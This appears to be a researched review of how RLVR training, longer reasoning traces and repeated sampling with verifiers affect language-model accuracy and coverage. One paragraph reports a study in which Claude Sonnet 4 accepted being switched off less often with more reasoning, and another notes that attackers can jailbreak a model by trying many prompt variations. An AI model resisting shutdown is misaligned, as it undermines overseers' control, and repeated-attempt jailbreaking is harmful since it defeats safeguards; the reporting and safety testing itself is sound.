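A low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical solutions. Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. If the base model would choose one token of a 1,000-token solution only once in 10,000 times, that token raises the perplexity by about 1%, even though the base model would almost never write that solution.

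Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's traces. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every k. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that imitation teaches kinds of steps that the base model lacks.

### Loss of variety

A trained model may lose coverage because its attempts become more alike. One sign is a drop in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.47 for the base model and 0.22 for the trained model at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

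They then raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. A higher temperature makes every token more random, which may change how the model words an approach without leading it to a different one. In the earlier example, the model might produce many more versions of the algebra but few attempts that split the problem into cases.

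### Lucky guesses

A model given 1,024 attempts at a problem gets credit if any answer is right, even if the reasoning behind it is nonsense. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once on about 64% of the problems. Base models might therefore catch up with RL-trained models just by guessing when allowed many attempts.

To check whether models were reaching correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand for problems that a model had solved in under 5% of its attempts. On grade-school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain why the base model overtakes the trained model in programming when both get many attempts, because a solution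 there has to pass a whole set of tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter version of Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times.

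The base model caught up with the trained model by the usual measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead by the stricter measure at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that test came out after the base model's training data. The two models differed little on two easier sets, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, possibly because its training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

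The measured gap depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge accepted some flawed solutions, that probably helped the base model, which produces more of them, and the true gap would be larger. But the judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, so it may have underrated the base model by rejecting sound solutions that were terse. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand. They compared only this one pair of models across the problem sets.

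They also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning from a reward on answers alone. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 10% of the time. (Again, the numbers are made up.) Overall, 26% of answers are right, and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the average advantages are

sound attempts: (0.90 − 0.26) / 0.44 = +1.46

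unsound attempts: (0.10 − 0.26) / 0.44 = −0.36

Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But individual lucky guesses still get positive advantages. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, nearly all of the model's answers to the easier training problems were correct after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the solutions behind those answers still contained errors.

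This argument is compatible with the view that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. A model that produced some sound attempts before RLVR and more after it would fit both.

### Longer and broader training

The trained models in these comparisons had mostly practised one kind of task, often for a few hundred steps. *ProRL* (2025) claims in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues' summary, it reported new reasoning patterns after training but also a loss in pass@k, and suggested that earlier experiments may have been too short and limited to one subject. Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough to widen coverage, because the extra steps in the Omni-MATH run reduced it.

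Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported that reinforcement learning significantly improved pass@k for k up to 1,024. The improvement was especially persistent on a recent set of programming problems, where lucky guesses are unlikely. The original model therefore often overtakes the trained one as k grows, but not always, even in programming.

### What ideal training would do

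There is a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to add few solutions. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, begins with an ideal case in which training has unlimited attempts at each problem and a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the base model's success rate on a problem is p, the trained model's rate is

p · e^β / (p · e^β + 1 − p)

where β determines how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. In other words, training multiplies the odds of success by e^β. If e^β is 50, a rate of 30% becomes 96% and a rate of 2% becomes 51%, while a rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Ideal training of this kind would neither lose solutions nor create any.

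If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only made a base model's correct attempts more frequent, sampling could achieve the same result. A program could draw attempts from the base model, check them, and keep right ones more often than wrong ones until it had the same mixture as the trained model. At a success rate of 2%, it would need 50 attempts on average to find one right answer. In this ideal case, RLVR would save computation without extending what the model can solve. That saving is still valuable because a user with a new question has no answer key to check attempts against.

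In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) also interpret RLVR as more efficient sampling, based on how the weights change. Every ten steps, they kept only the single strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix. Test accuracy on Countdown was only slightly lower than with ordinary training. This evidence is indirect, because such a simple change could mean that the model is just using abilities it already had, but it could also make new solutions possible.

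The ideal case treats each problem separately, so it leaves out transfer. Learning from one problem might raise a model's success rate on another from one in a million to one in ten. We can't tell from the formula how often this happens in real training.

### Protecting rarely solved problems

If ideal training loses nothing, the losses must come from how training works in practice. Zhou attributes them to "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in under 10% of attempts but often enough for a better than 40% chance of at least one success in 256. The 40% threshold corresponds to a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. On the harder of these problems, most groups of eight attempts contain no success, and meanwhile updates from other problems make the model's attempts less varied.

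Groups with no successful attempt probably wouldn't do much damage on their own. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, each training problem came up about 29 times, for 230 attempts in total. If a problem's success rate stayed at 2%, the model would have a 99% chance of solving it at least once. For much damage to occur, the success rate probably also has to fall before the first success, as in the example about splitting a problem into cases.

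Zhou's remedy tests each problem before training on it. An unchanged copy of the base model makes eight attempts. If at least one is right, ordinary GRPO goes ahead. If all eight fail, the program ignores the reward for that problem and instead penalises the trained model for drifting from the base model:

penalty = average over tokens of (log-probability under the trained model − log-probability under the base model)

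The test repeats every 100 steps. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time fails the test 85% of the time, and the program then protects that problem. While a problem is protected, the model can't learn from its own successes on it, so the method is better suited to preserving rare solutions than to finding new ones.

With this protection, Zhou reports a pass@256 of 73.0% on the Omni-MATH test problems, against 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. These numbers need independent confirmation. Zhou describes the first GRPO run as a new 1,000-step run, yet its pass@1 and pass@256 on both test sets are identical to the results of Yue and colleagues after 150 steps. Zhou also reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems of all kinds, which is impossible if both figures describe the same set, as they seem to.

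The table compares several ways of keeping a model's attempts varied.

| Method | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Groups of 32 attempts instead of 8 | Slightly higher coverage, still below the base model (Yue and colleagues) |
| Higher temperature after training | Slightly higher coverage, still below the base model (Yue and colleagues) |
| Penalty for drifting from the base model on every problem | Much lower pass@128 with similar pass@1 (Yue and colleagues); higher pass@256 but lower pass@1 (Zhou) |
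| Reward for high entropy | Higher pass@256 but lower pass@1 (Zhou) |
| Penalty only on problems that fail the test | Higher pass@1 and pass@256 (Zhou) |
| Stopping early | Pass@256 of 68.3% after 150 steps, against 63.9% after 450 (Yue and colleagues) |

The two studies reach different conclusions about a general penalty for drifting, perhaps because Zhou gave it 35 times as much weight. Larger groups make sense in theory. If 2% of attempts succeed, a group of 32 has a 48% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 15% for a group of 8. But the larger group needs four times as many attempts per step. Stopping early is the simplest option, and the run that supports it doesn't depend on Zhou's figures.

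### Helping the model to its first success

Protecting rare solutions doesn't help with problems that the model never solves. Developers can give the model outside help on those problems until some attempts succeed, then train it on them with reinforcement learning.

Cai, Fang and colleagues do this with a curriculum. They give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs to first succeed. They then pick 20 to 43 problems that the model solves rarely or never, have a teacher model write solutions, and train the model to imitate them. Finally, they apply GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They run this cycle three times.

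They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. They use "base" loosely, since some of the starting models had already learned to follow instructions or to reason. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the model solved the problem in 226 of these cases. The total number of failures fell only to 350, which implies that 38 cases went from solved to unsolved.

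The average for ordinary RLVR combines very different results. RLVR lowered Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%. Taken at face value, the second result clearly shows RLVR widening coverage without a teacher.

The low starting scores make both the curriculum's gains and this result harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 23.3% within 256 attempts. In experiments described earlier, the same model solved 62% to 73% of them in single attempts. Here, its reasoning mode may have been off, or a length limit may have cut its attempts short. If so, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish in time.

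The curriculum also combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues showed that imitating a stronger model can raise the whole pass@k curve. Cai, Fang and colleagues compare their method only with the starting model and ordinary RLVR, and a comparison with a model trained only to imitate the teacher's solutions would show how much reinforcement learning adds. The results suggest that a little outside help can widen a model's coverage, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is responsible.

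Putting worked examples in the prompt can also help. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added two solved examples to half of the training prompts at first, then steadily reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. The starting model, which had extra pretraining on Q, solved 0.0% of the test problems. Training with ordinary GRPO raised this to 5.0%, and training with the examples raised it to 26.3%.

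Before training, adding the examples to the prompt raised the success rate only to 0.4%. The reward also gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, so a group could be informative even if every program in it failed some tests. With a different training algorithm, the method improved results on three kinds of puzzle but worsened them on two others.

Even a rise from 0.0% to 26.3% doesn't prove that the solutions are new. The starting model made five attempts at each of 136 problems, or 680 in all. If it succeeded equally often on every problem, a success rate as high as 0.44% would be compatible with no successes. At that rate, it would solve about 68% of the problems within 256 attempts.

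### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that RLVR teaches a model nothing new may mean quite different things, and the evidence for each differs.

They may mean that RLVR adds no solutions *in principle*. Sampling can't test this, because a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. With unlimited attempts, the base model would eventually write any solution, however unlikely. By this standard, distillation adds nothing either, although Yue and colleagues present it as a method that does expand what a model can do. (Their sampler left out the least likely tokens at each step, which does rule out some solutions, but that is a setting of the sampler and not a limit of the model.)

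A more useful claim is that RLVR adds no solutions within a practical number of attempts. The AIME and programming comparisons by Yue and colleagues support this for several models with up to 32 billion parameters and fairly narrow training. But the AceReason-Nemotron results are evidence against it as a general rule, as are the results of Wen and colleagues if solutions are judged by whether their reasoning is sound. Whether a solution counts as new also depends on the number of attempts. Even 256 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. If training raises a success rate from 0.1% to 50%, someone with ten attempts would probably find the solution only after training, while someone with ten thousand would almost certainly have found it before.

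This matters when developers test a base model for dangerous abilities. If the model completes a harmful task once in 500 attempts, training could make it succeed routinely. Even if it fails all 500 times, developers can't assume that it will still fail after training.

The remaining claim is that RLVR leaves a model with fewer distinct solutions. This could mean that the model solves fewer problems or that it has fewer ways of solving each one. Pass@k measures only whether problems get solved, so a model that can solve a problem in five ways can have the same pass@k as a model that can solve it in only one. Entropy is a poor substitute for counting methods.

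The best-supported conclusion is that extended RLVR on a narrow set of problems can reduce a model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in a few hundred attempts at each. In the run that shows this most clearly, coverage fell by about 5 points, and most of the drop came after most of the gain in pass@1. But coverage rose for some models.

Results from the leading companies don't settle the question, because the companies generally publish scores for finished models without pass@k curves for their base models. A trained OpenAI system solved the unit distance problem, but that result doesn't show how often the base model would have solved it with thousands of attempts and a good checker. The training of such systems may also include imitation and many kinds of tasks, so even a clear gain over the base model wouldn't show which part of the training produced it. To settle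 the question, a company would have to take checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, give them the same new problems and the same large number of attempts, and check the reasoning as well as the answers.

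## What a longer trace buys

After training, developers and users can still change how much a model writes before it answers. The model can use a longer trace to try more alternatives, work further through one of them, or keep rechecking an answer it already has. We can't tell from accuracy alone which of these the extra text contains.

### How to make a trace longer

Users usually control the length of a trace by sending an effort level, such as "low" or "high", or a maximum number of thinking tokens along with the question. Models follow such requests loosely. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, found that their model couldn't keep to a token limit even after training for it. When they limited the number of steps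 instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps.

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen traces, as it did for R1-Zero. Long traces are hard to train on because each new token normally draws on all the earlier ones and so takes more compute than the last. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by limiting the model's context to the prompt and the last few thousand tokens. Training rollouts grew much longer and received higher rewards with about the same memory, and the method allows rollouts of over 100,000 tokens. Most of these experiments used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

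Budget forcing, which *s1* introduced, controls the length of a trace from outside the model. To shorten a trace, a program inserts the marker that closes it, and the model has to answer. To lengthen a trace, the program blocks that marker and appends "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

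Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,000 traces from a Gemini model. The resulting model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 when it ended its traces on its own, 53.3% when the team blocked the end of the trace twice, and 56.7% when they blocked it six times, at which point the score levelled off. Blocking it too often could send the model into loops. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so this well-known curve shows a rise from 15 solved problems to 17.

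The choice of word made little difference. With two blocks, "Alternatively" and "Hmm" left the AIME score at 50.0%, and both matched "Wait" on graduate-level science questions. If the extra text had mainly opened new approaches, "Alternatively" might have done better than "Wait", though a test this small could easily miss the difference.

### Accuracy by effort in 2026 models

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes scores and costs at each effort level. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in small interactive environments whose rules it must discover by acting. The table combines ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Costs are per task for Claude Opus 4.8 and, apparently, for the whole test for GPT-6 Astra.

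| Effort | Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-1 | Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | Astra, ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.2%, $49,791 |
| Low | 88.0%, $0.67 | 62.2%, $1.68 | 17.5%, $38,166 |
| Medium | 91.5%, $0.91 | 71.7%, $2.39 | 38.6%, $48,090 |
| High | 92.0%, $1.04 | 72.1%, $2.74 | 54.8%, $40,705 |
| Extra high | – | – | 59.3%, $37,317 |
| Maximum | 92.5%, $2.33 | – | 62.7%, $26,098 |

Opus gets most of its gain from the first increases in effort. Going from low to medium effort on ARC-AGI-2 adds 9.5 points for 71 cents per task, and going from medium to high adds 0.4 points for another 35 cents. On ARC-AGI-1, maximum effort costs more than twice as much as high effort and adds half a point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical.

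Astra's results are less regular. Its score rose steeply from low to maximum effort, but was twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, probably because thinking more before each move saved so many moves that the model produced less text in total. These scores come from a setup in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In another setup, which preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long histories, Astra scored 96.7% to 99.9% at every effort level. On this test, keeping earlier reasoning mattered far more than the amount of new reasoning.

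A model can use a much larger budget when its work runs over many calls. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to April 2026 in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Extra budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro (programming) and HealthBench (medicine).

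These gains come from repeated calls and submissions rather than a single longer trace. On the five main tests, McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had reportedly peaked. They used the rest of the budget for further calls, tool use where the test allowed it, and new submissions. A question counted as solved if *any* submission was right, so the curves could never fall.

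### Why long attempts fail although long budgets help

Within a single problem, longer attempts are often wrong more often, even when a larger budget raises accuracy. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one problem. (The numbers are made up.)

| How the attempt begins | Attempts | Length | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the right approach | 6 | 3,000 tokens | 6 |
| With a wrong approach | 4 | 9,000 tokens | 2 |

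If a program stops every attempt at 4,000 tokens, six of the ten answers are right. Raising the limit to 10,000 helps, bringing the total to eight. All six attempts that finish within 4,000 tokens are right, but only two of the four longer ones are. A bad start made those four both longer and less likely to succeed. The extra length didn't cause the failures, since two of the four needed it to reach the right answer.

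In the *s1* experiments, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues resampled each answer until its trace was shorter than a set limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. On a question they inspected, the model went straight to the right approach under the 4,000-token limit and backtracked a lot under the 8,000-token limit. Selecting short attempts is an inefficient way to raise accuracy, however, because the tightest limit took an average of 655 tries per answer.

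Differences in difficulty distort comparisons between problems, as they did in the studies of backtracking. To find out whether length itself does harm, experimenters have to vary the budget on the same question.

### Tasks on which more reasoning hurts

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning for longer than a question requires. Gema and colleagues note that earlier studies treated it mainly as wasted computation, such as long deliberation over trivial questions. In their own experiments, they looked for inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the "controlled" condition, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the "natural" condition, they sampled five answers per question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length.

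The simplest task states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and asks how many fruits you have. Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but when it reasoned at length, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. Its traces often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. A variant resembles a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, but asks only how many rooms the text mentions. Models recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. For o3, adding distractors improved accuracy, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

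Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study are by far the best predictor (a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades), but Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. In the longest traces on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, models tried one configuration after another and kept doubting deductions they had already made.

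The natural condition is subject to the selection effect described above, because an attempt that gets distracted early will probably be both longer and wrong, even if writing more does no harm. R1's accuracy on the fruit question with five distractors fell from 70% in the shortest attempts to 30% in the longest, but the controlled condition showed no such fall. Gema and colleagues also found steeper declines on the logic puzzles in the natural condition, and suggest that models are worse at choosing their own reasoning length than at following a budget. The selection effect could also explain this pattern.

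Opus 4's decline on the fruit question is better evidence because it appeared in both conditions. But the controlled prompts used phrases such as "think harder", which may have suggested that the question was hard. The results also depend on the task. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, and o3 improved with more reasoning when the distractors were code.

Gema and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about whether they mind being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepts shutdown 60% of the time without reasoning and 47% with the most reasoning. o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most other safety questions showed no clear trend. Stated preferences may not predict what a model would do, but the result is a good reason to run safety tests at several effort levels.

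The tests stop at models from mid-2025, so it is unclear whether newer models still fail on these tasks. Related problems persist in 2026 models. Astra's low score at low effort shows that some reasoning can be worse than none. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in replays, models abandoned correct hypotheses and held on to wrong ones.

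### Why a continued search stays near its first idea

A model can also continue by building on a complete earlier answer. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of doing this. In the first, the model summarises its answer and tries again from the summary. In the second, it criticises the answer and revises it. In the third, it keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading three of them.

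They looked for "attractors", groups of similar answers that the process seldom leaves. To find them, a program sorted the answers into clusters by meaning and estimated how often the process moved from one cluster to another. A set of states A counts as an attractor only if the chance of leaving it at the next step is below 10%:

P(next state is outside A | current state is in A) < 0.1

States around the attractor must also lead into it more than 90% of the time, and it may not contain a smaller set that qualifies as an attractor. Across three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B) and three sets of mathematics problems and games, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four states.

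In one run, the model was asked to find a number connected with the diagonals of a 1,001-sided polygon. Its first three answers contained different errors but gave the same wrong number. From the fourth answer on, it gave the same false argument for that number each time. Rance and colleagues suspect that the model tends to reuse whatever reasoning is already in its prompt.

Staying put is useful if the answer is right, so the 53.8% isn't a failure rate. To estimate the harm, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, exactly one run ended in an attractor with only wrong answers, although the model found a right answer in the other run. Since only one of the two attractors in each of these pairs was an avoidable failure, the share of avoidable failures among all attractors was at least half of 15.4%, or 7.7%. Attractors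 ended 74.7% of runs, so escaping the avoidable failures could raise accuracy by at least 0.747 × 7.7 = 5.8 points.

Their remedy is to pick one of the three models at random for every call, since one model may not get stuck on the same wrong answer as another. In one case, gpt-oss-120b kept giving the wrong answer 17,424. Gemma used a different method and got a worse answer, 132. When gpt-oss-120b reconciled the two, it first got 263, which was also wrong, and then the correct answer, 69,169.

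Compared with gpt-oss-120b alone, mixing cut the share of runs that entered an attractor early from about 53% to 32%. Averaged over methods and problem sets, the per-problem results imply a smaller gain in coverage (here, the share of problems with a right answer at any point in the run), from about 75.0% to 77.3%. Rephrasing the question or raising the sampling temperature didn't clearly help, so random variation alone doesn't seem to be enough.

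Simple mixing didn't improve final answers, because it also made the process more likely to move away from correct ones. Rance and colleagues therefore used gpt-oss-120b for about 83% of calls at the start and raised its share to 100% by the end, which improved final accuracy by 2.2 points on olympiad problems and 2.3 on games. The problem depends on the task. Attractors were rarer on ARC-AGI-1, where single models entered one early in 8% to 26% of runs.

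### Where the extra text goes

None of these experiments counted distinct alternatives at each effort level, so any division of the added length is an inference.

On problems a model solves easily, most of the extra text is probably repetition. Earlier sections described traces that restate one candidate answer many times, and the small gains from budget forcing are consistent with this. Attractors look like the same repetition on a larger scale, but Rance and colleagues treated each long trace as a single call, so they didn't show that attractors form within a trace.

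On hard mathematics problems, more of the trace probably goes into continuing one line of work. As noted earlier, Qwen3-8B wrote most of its AIME text before its first candidate answer, which leaves less room for rechecking. The Prefix Sliding experiments also suggest this, since Qwen3-1.7B kept its accuracy without retraining while seeing only the prompt and the last 4,096 tokens. If the model had needed a full list of abandoned branches, losing the older text should have lowered its accuracy. Continuing a calculation often requires only the latest result. But a model that can't see its old attempts may also repeat them.

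New alternatives probably make up a large share of a trace only where attempts are short and easy to check. The Game of 24 is an example, and reasoning models tried far more solutions on it than on MATH-500.

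## Many independent attempts, and choosing among them

A model that keeps extending one trace tends to stay near its first idea. A fresh attempt at the same question starts without the earlier mistakes, so sampling many attempts is an obvious way to get more breadth. It only pays off if at least one attempt is right and something then picks that one out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write this as a product:

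final accuracy = coverage × conversion

Coverage, as before, is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Conversion is the share of those problems for which the selection method selects a correct answer.

### Why coverage rises slowly

On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for pass@k implies. Over a whole set of problems, progress is much slower. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per problem with models from before the reasoning era. Llama 3 8B covered 82.9% of 128 MATH problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. The small model Gemma 2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contests. Most of their curves roughly fit

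coverage ≈ exp(−c · k^(−b))

where k is the number of attempts and the positive constants b and c depend on the model and the problem set.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how fast progress on each problem can add up to slow progress overall. Take four problems that a model solves in 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts. (The numbers are made up.)

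| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 25 percentage points to coverage in the middle of the range, because about one more of the four problems becomes likely to be solved. The average success rate alone doesn't predict coverage. If all four problems had the average rate of 2.8%, a hundred attempts would cover 94% of them instead of 43%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, therefore model the whole spread of success rates when they forecast coverage. Using models with under a billion parameters, they found that developers who plan to sample many times should train a smaller model on more data than usual, since the same compute budget then allows more attempts.

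Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the formula holds for large k only if the problem set has enough very hard problems. The density of problems with success rate p must be roughly proportional to p^(b−1) when p is near zero. If b is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share only to a tenth.

They found the same pattern in attempts to get models to answer harmful requests, where an attacker succeeds if any variation of a prompt gets through. A model that refuses 99.9% of the variations still has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 1,000 attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the pattern, because attacks on it succeeded faster than the law predicts. Every prompt in the test eventually worked on it, so there were no very resistant prompts to slow the rise in the success rate.

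### Ways of choosing one answer

The simplest method is a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. It needs no judge, but it only works if the right answer is more common than every wrong one. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote among three attempts is right 35% of the time, and a vote among 101 only about 2% of the time. Extra attempts make the vote worse on this problem, even though they almost guarantee that at least one attempt is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit a "modal ceiling".

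Another method, best-of-n, uses a trained scorer to rate each of n attempts and submits the one with the highest score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a good scorer can pick out a right answer that appears only once, which a vote would miss. In practice, the scorer may not be good enough. On the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues tried voting, best-of-n and a vote weighted by the scorer's ratings. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the largest gain for any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

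Right answers may still be recognisable despite that failure. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer to grade-school problems, and over 90% used valid reasoning, even on problems the model rarely solved. A better scorer could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify right answers.

A program can check code and formal proofs. With 250 attempts, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 56% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite, up from 15.9% with one attempt. But 11.3% of the benchmark's issues had tests that could pass on one run and fail on another with the same code.

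Yang and colleagues compared selection methods on identical pools of three attempts from five inexpensive reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. On programming tasks, the model that wrote the attempts also judged them, and submitted a correct program in 376 of 500 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples raised this to 453. Most of the difference arose because the judge often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised its total to 437. On mathematics, judging with the same fallback got 186 of 292 right, while voting got 182 and cost 12% to 21% less.

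### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

A common strategy is to keep sampling until an attempt passes the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and a share a of the wrong ones, and the model is right with probability p on each attempt. Then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

wrong share = (1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a)

This formula, which *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives for selecting training data, doesn't include the number of attempts. More sampling makes it more likely that some answer passes, but doesn't make an accepted answer more trustworthy. The table shows the results for a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers.

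| Success rate of the model on the problem | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |

Consider a test with two problems, one that the model solves half the time and one that it solves 1% of the time. With unlimited attempts, coverage is 100%, but the submitted answers are right only 56% of the time.

The best number of attempts can also be small. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the score is 0 when nothing passes, the system averages 0.22 points on these two problems with one attempt, 0.36 with up to four, and 0.12 with up to a hundred. The easy problem usually passes within a few attempts, so most of the answers accepted later are wrong answers to the hard one.

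Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled simple programs, kept those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran much more thorough tests on them. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs failed the thorough tests. For some of these models, even unlimited sampling couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero if the penalty was high enough.

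Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. They may be right, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption, because a lower success rate raises the share of accepted programs that are wrong even if the verifier catches the same proportion of errors. Their results also come largely from tasks with poor tests, so we can't use them to determine how low the limit is for a well-tested program.

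As with repeated checks, more tests help only if they catch different errors. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests to choose among 64 candidate programs for tasks whose descriptions contained a false premise. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made no difference on one problem set and reduced measured selection failures by only 2.6 points on another. Apparently the false premise had affected the tests too, so the extra tests mostly repeated the same mistake.

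Verifiers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues tested solutions that the dataset lists as correct for 122 programming-contest problems, and for 35 of the problems, at least one such solution failed the tests. With repeated sampling, these errors mostly waste attempts.

### How far selection can move a model

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but it does change which answers a user sees. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare sets of final answers, can measure the size of this change. Rank all the answers a model might give by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n · u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor, over the answers that the selection picks, is

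D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ties between scores can only make D smaller, so this is the maximum. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. Discarding the worse half of a model's answers takes one bit of selection, and each additional bit halves the number of answers left.

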